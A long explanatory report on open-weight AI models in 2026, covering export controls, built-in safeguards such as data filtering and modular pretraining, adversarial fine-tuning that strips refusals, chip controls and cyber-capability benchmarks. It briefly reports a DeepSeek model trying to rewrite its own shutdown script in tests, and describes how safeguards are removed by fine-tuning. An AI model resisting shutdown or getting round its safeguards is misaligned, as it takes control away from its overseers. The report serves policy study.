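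The Chinese draft takes nearly the opposite approach to the American order of June, which restricted foreigners' use of models that stayed on company servers. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft does not restrict such use, whether through a website, an app or an API, but it does cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. It thus favours access that a Chinese company, or its government, can later cut off. Like the American rule of January 2025, it exempts technology that is already public, so people could go on using K3 and earlier models.

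The effect on future open models is less clear. The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, but a company whose next model contained restricted technology might still need a licence to publish it. CNAS analysts described the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the government appears not to have issued final rules by early December. If it adopts the draft and refuses licences for the strongest models, it could delay open-weight releases more than any American ban on their use, at least until developers elsewhere caught up.

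## Safeguards built into open-weight models, 2023 to 2026

An export licence can delay the publication of a model's weights, but it doesn't change what people can do with the model afterwards. The developer can change that, but only before publication. Since 2023, researchers have looked for protections that stay in the weights. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has worked best so far, at least for specialist biology, but few open-weight developers have described doing it in any detail.

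### Protections lost on publication

A company that runs its own model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts and pass every request through a separate filter. It can also withdraw a faulty version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, draw this contrast in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of 16 unsolved problems.

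A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but users don't have to run them. When the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model in November 2026, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with DeepSeek's filters on and 40% of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The weights contain the model's trained refusals. Developers usually add these late in training by rewarding the model for declining dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, and anyone with the weights can train it further, or fine-tune it, to respond differently. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, and businesses routinely fine-tune models for their own work. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of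 open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. These versions are now popular and easy to get, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

### Filtering the training data

A model that never learned a subject has no hidden knowledge of it for fine-tuning to bring out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from all the text and others from filtered versions.

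The filter had two stages. A simple program first searched the training documents for terms from a list based on 24,453 documents about risky biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small language model then estimated how likely each of the rest was to be about the unwanted subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms. This removed 8% to 9% of the documents, including many harmless ones.

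The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a weapons-related biology test, and about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about the missing subject. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

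Even so, the attack took only 17 hours on two chips, so computing power would not stop a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text might be harder to get. The fairly harmless text they used came from a research project that had cost over $200,000. Compiling truly dangerous instructions would require scarcer experts, although nobody knows how much of this text an attacker would need. The test also measured background knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon, and the models were much weaker than the best open ones.

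OpenAI had less success when it cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. The two models may have differed in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that gpt-oss could still learn enough from the remaining data.

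Filtering training data also seems to be better at keeping out knowledge than at preventing bad behaviour. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into misbehaving than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no rare facts to produce abuse, whereas detailed virology comes from a small share of the training documents.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

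Filtering has to happen before the main training, which is too expensive to repeat whenever someone identifies a new danger. Many researchers have therefore tried to remove knowledge from finished models. Unlearning methods train a model to do badly on a chosen subject. A related method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity whenever the subject comes up. Some designers simulate an attacker during training so the model learns to withstand fine-tuning.

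The designers of these methods often report that their safeguards survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same kinds of safeguards, the best last several hundred fine-tuning steps and many fail within dozens. One step can use several examples, so the figures are not directly comparable. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) likewise concludes that current unlearning fails after "just a few steps" of hostile fine-tuning. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

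Some of these safeguards fail even when nobody is attacking them. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on ordinary Wikipedia text, its protection quickly wore off, apparently because circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge without erasing it. The filtered models still lacked that knowledge after fine-tuning. A company could therefore disable circuit breaking by accident while adapting a model to answer customers' questions.

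Early claims about these safeguards were too optimistic, partly because designers tested their own work against a narrow range of attacks. Model safeguards have no public test comparable to the competition that selected the AES encryption standard. Casper and colleagues found that existing test kits cover only some ways to modify a model and that results depend heavily on the attacker's settings.

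### Removable modules

Filtering takes dangerous knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but this is very expensive for large models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method, GRAM, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Most of them work at AE Studio, a technology company, and others work at Anthropic.

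GRAM adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject, alongside a large core that is always on. If *h* is the input to a layer, *E*₁ the core and *E*₂ to *E*₅ the modules for four subjects, the output is

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*h*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*h*) + *m*₅*E*₅(*h*),

where each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Virology knowledge therefore collects in its own module. The developer can later switch that module off, or delete it before publishing the weights. Four modules give 16 possible combinations from a single training run.

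Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. GRAM removed the model's knowledge of each subject about as well as filtering did and kept its knowledge of the others. Producing five versions of the model by filtering took five times as much training as producing them with GRAM. The pattern held for models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights.

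GRAM did better than filtering when half the training text had no subject labels, which are also missing from much of the text on the internet. On the unwanted subject, the filtered model performed as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while the GRAM model performed only as well as one 60% of the way through. GRAM probably did better because once a module has begun to specialize, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabeled text.

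These results don't yet show that GRAM would protect a published model. Roland and colleagues attacked it with about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount used on the *Deep Ignorance* models. They also don't know how the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant would affect the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. A developer that wants only a public version could just filter its training data. GRAM is more attractive to a company that wants to publish a safer model while selling the full one to approved customers.

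*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes REX, a method for removing hazardous knowledge from mixture-of-experts models that have already finished their main training. These models send each token to a few of many specialized parts called experts. REX adds new experts, moves hazardous knowledge into them and deletes them before release, so developers would not have to retrain the model from scratch. It then uses a light form of unlearning to remove any hazardous knowledge that remains. Because unlearning has so often failed when outsiders tested it, REX needs outside testing too.

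### Outside documents and cyber skills

Someone can give a model the knowledge its developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models 1,000 biology questions, each with a research summary containing the answer, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

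O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which a model searches hundreds of papers and combines what it finds. A model ignorant of biology might search badly, as a human novice would. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that future models could work out the missing knowledge.

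Cyber skills are harder to remove because they overlap with ordinary programming. To write secure code or repair a flaw, a model has to recognize the mistakes an attacker would exploit. Moonshot AI tried to separate the two in Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026, by removing cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks while keeping general programming. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions.

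The restricted model therefore failed about twice as often, but it still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot had slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability without stopping it. The restriction may barely hinder an attacker who can try again after each failure. It also hurts defenders, since the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate its July break-in might have been less useful with weaker cyber skills.

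### Testing for the worst case

If a determined user can remove a safeguard, a developer needs to know what the model could do without it. Most safety tests measure how often the released version refuses, so they are of little use for judging a modified copy. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tested what an attacker could achieve by modifying it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing power, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, and it almost completely stopped without losing general ability. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

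These versions did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. In external biology tests, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

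OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to existing dangers. Like the US government's marginal-risk test, its comparison can also miss how small increases in risk add up. The result covers only attacks using 2025 methods, and better methods may later draw more dangerous capabilities from the same weights, when OpenAI can no longer withdraw them. Still, the test gave OpenAI evidence it could act on before deciding whether to release the weights.

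### Staged release

A developer can also learn about a model by offering it as an online service first and publishing the weights later. If users find a serious problem before then, the developer can retrain the model or withhold the weights. This is the closest an open-weight developer can get to the limited experiments that van de Poel recommends for new technologies. It works only if the online-only period is long enough for the developer to learn something. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish its weights by 4 November, 11 days later.

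Casper and colleagues also consider partial technical measures. A developer could publish most of a model and keep some layers on its own servers, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. It could lock the model to particular secure chips, but few users have them. Or it could publish the weights in an encrypted form that runs only on inputs the developer has approved, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than Kimi K3 has.

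### Adoption by late 2026

Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded language models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organization. The documents for six models mentioned filtering or selecting data for safety, often in only a few sentences, and some were referring to data used late in training. Only the gpt-oss documents reported tests of hostile modification, and none mentioned training a model to resist modification or releasing it in stages. Among the Chinese models, the documents for Alibaba's Qwen3 briefly mentioned data selection, while those for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these measures. The documents may not describe every safeguard the developers used.

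A later count by the research firm SemiAnalysis covered Chinese developers more fully. Among 857 releases by nine leading companies up to mid-September 2026, including closed models, the firm found only nine releases with safety results published at launch. Three of those dealt with cyberattacks or biological risks, according to Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The problem extends beyond China. *Beyond the Binary* found large differences in safety practices among developers and countries, and no widely adopted standards.

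Two Chinese companies then went further. Moonshot published its comparison of filtered and unfiltered models in October, and on 3 December DeepSeek published a policy for deciding which weights to release. DeepSeek will compare each new model with existing ones on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The conditions below come from ChinaTechNews.

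| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Risk analysis, protective measures, consideration of a phased release, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Analysis showing a safety margin below DeepSeek's "red lines", and committee approval |

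Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect its online service, according to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). This improves on testing only the protected version, but it is less demanding than OpenAI's test unless DeepSeek also tries to train away the model's refusals. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

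The committee consists mainly of DeepSeek's own staff, and the company hasn't promised to publish its full analyses of the most capable models. The tiers are also relative, so if a competitor publishes a dangerous model, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek falls into L1 and faces only standard procedures. As of 5 December, the policy is two days old, so nobody can yet say whether it will stop any releases.

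### What would make safeguards the default

Filtering takes little computing power, but developers have other reasons to avoid it. A crude filter removes useful science, and a company may discover the damage only after months of training. Removing virology from a model rarely attracts customers, and the benefits go mostly to people who will never use the model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models.

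Competitors weaken the incentive further. A determined attacker can choose a developer that takes no precautions, as with DNA suppliers, so filtering nine leading models does little if an unfiltered tenth is just as capable. Filtering helps more if the tenth is well behind, because attackers then have to wait for it to catch up. The precautions taken by developers of the most capable open models, who are mostly Chinese, therefore matter more than those taken by others.

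Shared tools could lower the cost of filtering, as free certificates did for web encryption. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtering code and models, but not the dangerous text they removed. Other developers could adapt the code, but they would still need experts to decide what to filter in each field and language.

Governments could also pay for safer models. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, payable only when they deliver open-weight models that meet set standards for performance and safety. Federal agencies would also favour such models when buying AI. This would give developers a commercial reason to add safeguards, provided that the standards included attacks by independent testers. Without those tests, developers could be paid for safeguards that a few dozen training steps would remove.

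Regulation has put little pressure on open-weight developers so far. The US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Proposals for compulsory testing have not become law. TNW reported that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on cyberattacks or biological weapons. A Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework in September 2026 that covers models escaping their test environments and deceiving their testers, but Antipov notes that it sets no compulsory thresholds for the most powerful models.

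China's draft export controls of October may have more influence. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. Moonshot announced its filtered model eight days after the draft appeared, too soon for the draft to have prompted the filtering. But officials had been discussing limits with other leading Chinese companies since July, and a developer that expects such rules has good reason to remove hacking skills from its model before applying for a licence. Hedlin also wants the United States to share its safety methods with China, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. American researchers have already published many of these methods, so Chinese companies could use them without waiting for an agreement.

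## Limits on chips and distillation, 2022 to 2026

Safeguards built into a model's weights require a developer willing to add them. A government can also try to limit what developers need to build a model. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and American AI companies have tried to stop Chinese rivals from training on their models' answers. Even so, by the summer of 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had moved closer to the best closed ones. In November the Chinese company Z.ai missed the planned date for its next flagship model, and someone familiar with the matter partly blamed the American companies' defences.

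### Why training needs so many chips

During training, a model predicts each piece of a text, and software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. This process repeats over trillions of words. Training V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, according to DeepSeek's technical report, or some 320 years on a single chip. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips at once and finished in about two months. Because the chips were all adjusting the same weights, they had to exchange results constantly. A developer therefore can't easily replace them with thousands of computers scattered around the internet.

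Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, even for a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3. A chip shortage can therefore delay new models, but it does almost nothing to stop people from running copies of existing ones.

Few companies supply these chips. Nvidia designs most of those used for training, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. All three use American technology, which gives US officials some power over each.

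### The controls since October 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on how fast they calculate and one on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The department extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023.

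Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the H20, a chip much less suited to training. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, and in December said it would let approved Chinese customers buy the far stronger H200. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account, still describes a long-term trend towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". Even strict rules take time to work, because chips last for years. An H800 that a Chinese company bought legally in 2023 could still be training models in 2026.

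### Smuggling and rented computing

Some chips reach China illegally. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand the year before. The range is wide because nobody can count the shipments that officials missed. Enforcement has also become a political issue. In November 2026 House Democrats asked for records of the Megaspeed case, an investigation into whether a company in Singapore diverted Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

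Renting chips is easier than smuggling them because the chips never have to enter China. A Chinese company can pay a data centre in Malaysia, for example, for computing time and direct the work from home. A caption in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. If so, Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model of July 2026, was developed using the kind of chips that the controls were supposed to keep from its developer.

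### Distillation and the defences against it

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer pay fewer experts to write examples and skip some of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. Answers that include the reasoning steps are the most useful, because the weaker model can learn a method from them as well as a result. The developer still needs chips for the basic training, so distillation helps it do more with a limited supply of chips but can't replace them.

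American companies' terms of service forbid rivals to distil their models. Such terms are hard to enforce, especially against a company in China, so the American companies also rely on technical defences. They close accounts that send suspicious patterns of questions, and they often show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. In September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with Moonshot, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much Moonshot's models gained from them.

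Defences against distillation work only as well as those of the least protected strong model. Reuters reported in November that Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. A person familiar with the company said the safeguards had still slowed its work.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published its first comparison of how well open and closed models can hack. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The institute looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well and counted the months between release dates.

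It first gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest tasks suited someone with technical training but little security experience, and the hardest suited someone with more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

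A longer test, The Last Ones, measured whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives this test less weight because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The test also doesn't show whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

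AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. In its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Its report also describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, which was the main practical reason for measuring it.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models in the comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. An attacker who can afford many more attempts with an open model may make up for some of the difference in skill.

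The test has several limits. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results cover only hacking. AISI also warned that they did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April.

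Kimi K3 had not matched them by late July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, found that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. The institutes also asked K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It never managed to run code of its choice, which the best models did for 20 of the flaws on average. The assessment does not estimate the gap in months. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2 but solved none of the challenges in the hardest set.

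Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer. On 29 September, Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that the model could build complete working attacks by itself, an ability the company had first seen in Mythos Preview. American officials had published their own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, when it gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing, so they had little more than five months to prepare. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the research group Epoch AI reached a fairly similar figure. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

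Gaps in general ability are often shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted back from the day each model's weights became public to the first day a closed model with at least the same score was available. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks models can complete.

| Source and measure | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
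| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | Open models in general | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, general ability | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
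| Raschka, general ability | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |

All these figures measure the gap from a closed model's public release or announcement. As Raschka points out, the companies may have had equally capable private models earlier. A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when models improve quickly. Mozilla estimated that a 4.4-month gap meant the best closed model could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open model could.

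Chip controls don't explain the whole gap. Amazon doesn't need a licence to buy chips for its American data centres, yet Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, came out further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Skill, budget and a company's willingness to publish its best work also matter. The gap has narrowed since 2025, but this doesn't show that the controls failed, because it might have narrowed faster without them.

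### The rule on overseas data centres

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on shipping chips to China (BIS 2026). The rule controls the supply of chips, not the rental of computing power. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

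The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Cornelißen converts this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s. Since the H100 calculates at about the same speed as the H800, the chip used to train DeepSeek V3, 750 H100s could repeat that training in roughly five months. The limit would therefore allow the training of a model like those of early 2025, but probably not one that could compete with the best models of late 2026.

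A Chinese company might try to spread its work over several data centres, each below the limit, so the rule adds together sites that are networked to work as one. It also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating those customers' computing from everyone else's. But a supplier has to know who the customers are, which could be difficult to find out if an intermediary rents the chips in its own name.

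Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Some of the burden will fall on businesses there that have nothing to do with China.

The same document formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its unenforced control on the weights of closed models. The United States dropped its only general export rule on copying weights in the same week that it tightened the rules on the chips used to produce them.

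### GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that American measures were slowing the two Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November but had not done so. One source said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

The missed date is the only release delay anyone has observed, and as of early December it amounts to days or weeks. AI companies often miss their own deadlines for ordinary technical reasons. The new chip rule can't have caused much of the delay, because the month was more than half over when the rule took effect and existing rentals can continue until February.

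The longer delays in the Reuters account are forecasts. Z.ai hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but one source thought the rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027. It may not lose all of it, since data centres can stay under the limit or apply for licences. Ahmed (2026), in the Tom's Hardware analysis *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors.

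Both companies are already adapting. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built from an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly switched on a data centre of its own that uses Chinese chips.

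Data centre owners apparently expect to lose business. The Business Times reported that some in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later, although the rule may not be the only cause. If American AI companies take over the capacity, they will gain the computing power that their Chinese rivals lose.

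Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, but it makes far fewer chips. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the largest data centres in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee. In December DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial customer traffic for one of its models, according to the news site TechNode. Serving customers is easier than training models, but each Huawei chip used to serve customers can free an Nvidia chip for training.

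### A model of the wait for the next release

Delaying one company's model may give defenders less extra time than it seems to, because another company can publish first. Suppose a closed model has a new capability that *n* open-weight developers could each match with their next release. If each developer releases a model every *T* months, at independent random times, the chance that none has released one after *t* months is (1 − *t*/*T*)ⁿ. Integrating this from 0 to *T* gives an average wait of *T*/(*n* + 1) for the first matching release.

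If three developers each release a model every six months, the average wait for the next release is 1.5 months. The table shows how that wait changes if a control doubles the interval for some of them.

| Developers slowed from 6 months to 12 | Average wait for the next release |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 months |
| One | 1.75 months |
| Two | About 2.1 months |
| All three | 3 months |

Slowing one developer adds about a week. Even if that developer stopped publishing, the average would rise only to 2 months. Slowing all three adds a month and a half, most of it from slowing the last one. This is a reason to prefer limits on an input that all the developers share to sanctions on a single company such as Moonshot. With an extra month and a half, maintainers of open-source software could fix about 150 more of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, at the rate of about 100 a month they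 achieved between May and November 2026.

The calculation leaves out that developers don't time their releases independently, because they watch one another and share some suppliers. It also leaves out the smaller updates they publish between major models. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro little more than three months after those of K3. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot called K3.1 Pro its most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion class. Six months is therefore too long an interval if an update can bring the new capability. On the other hand, a developer may need several releases to catch up, especially if a lack of chips makes each model weaker as well as later. A company may also decide not to publish a model it has built.

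Open-weight models from American developers also limit what controls on China can achieve. According to Raschka, on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and Amazon's Ergo matched the level a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. Without Chinese models, the best open-weight model would therefore have been about three months further behind closed models. Even completely successful controls on Chinese developers would add no more than that to the lag on this index, unless American companies also waited longer to publish their models.

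### Delay or substitution

The best evidence that chip controls slow Chinese developers comes from the developers themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Moonshot's expectation that the time between its releases could double is further evidence. Supporters can also argue that chips are much harder to copy than software and that limiting them doesn't restrict anyone's use of existing open models. A delay also gives defenders time, even if the developer eventually finds another supplier.

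Critics reply that each restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei instead of Nvidia, and that Huawei's chips then improve with the money and experience that large customers bring. Once Chinese companies can train their best models on Chinese chips, American officials will have little left to withhold. The encryption controls similarly helped foreign software companies such as Brokat.

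Chips take much longer to replace than encryption software, however. Brokat's programmers needed only published algorithms and ordinary computers, while Huawei needs factories, and the United States and its allies restrict the machines that go into them. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022, so it would have supported Huawei in any case. The controls have probably sped up that effort, but Huawei is still far from able to supply everyone who wants to train a large model. For the next year or two, the delay the controls cause seems likely to outweigh the push they give to Chinese substitutes. After that, the balance depends on how quickly Huawei can increase production, which is hard to forecast from outside.

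A shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Tighter chip controls could therefore slow the development of the next Kimi or GLM model but give its developer a stronger reason to release the weights.
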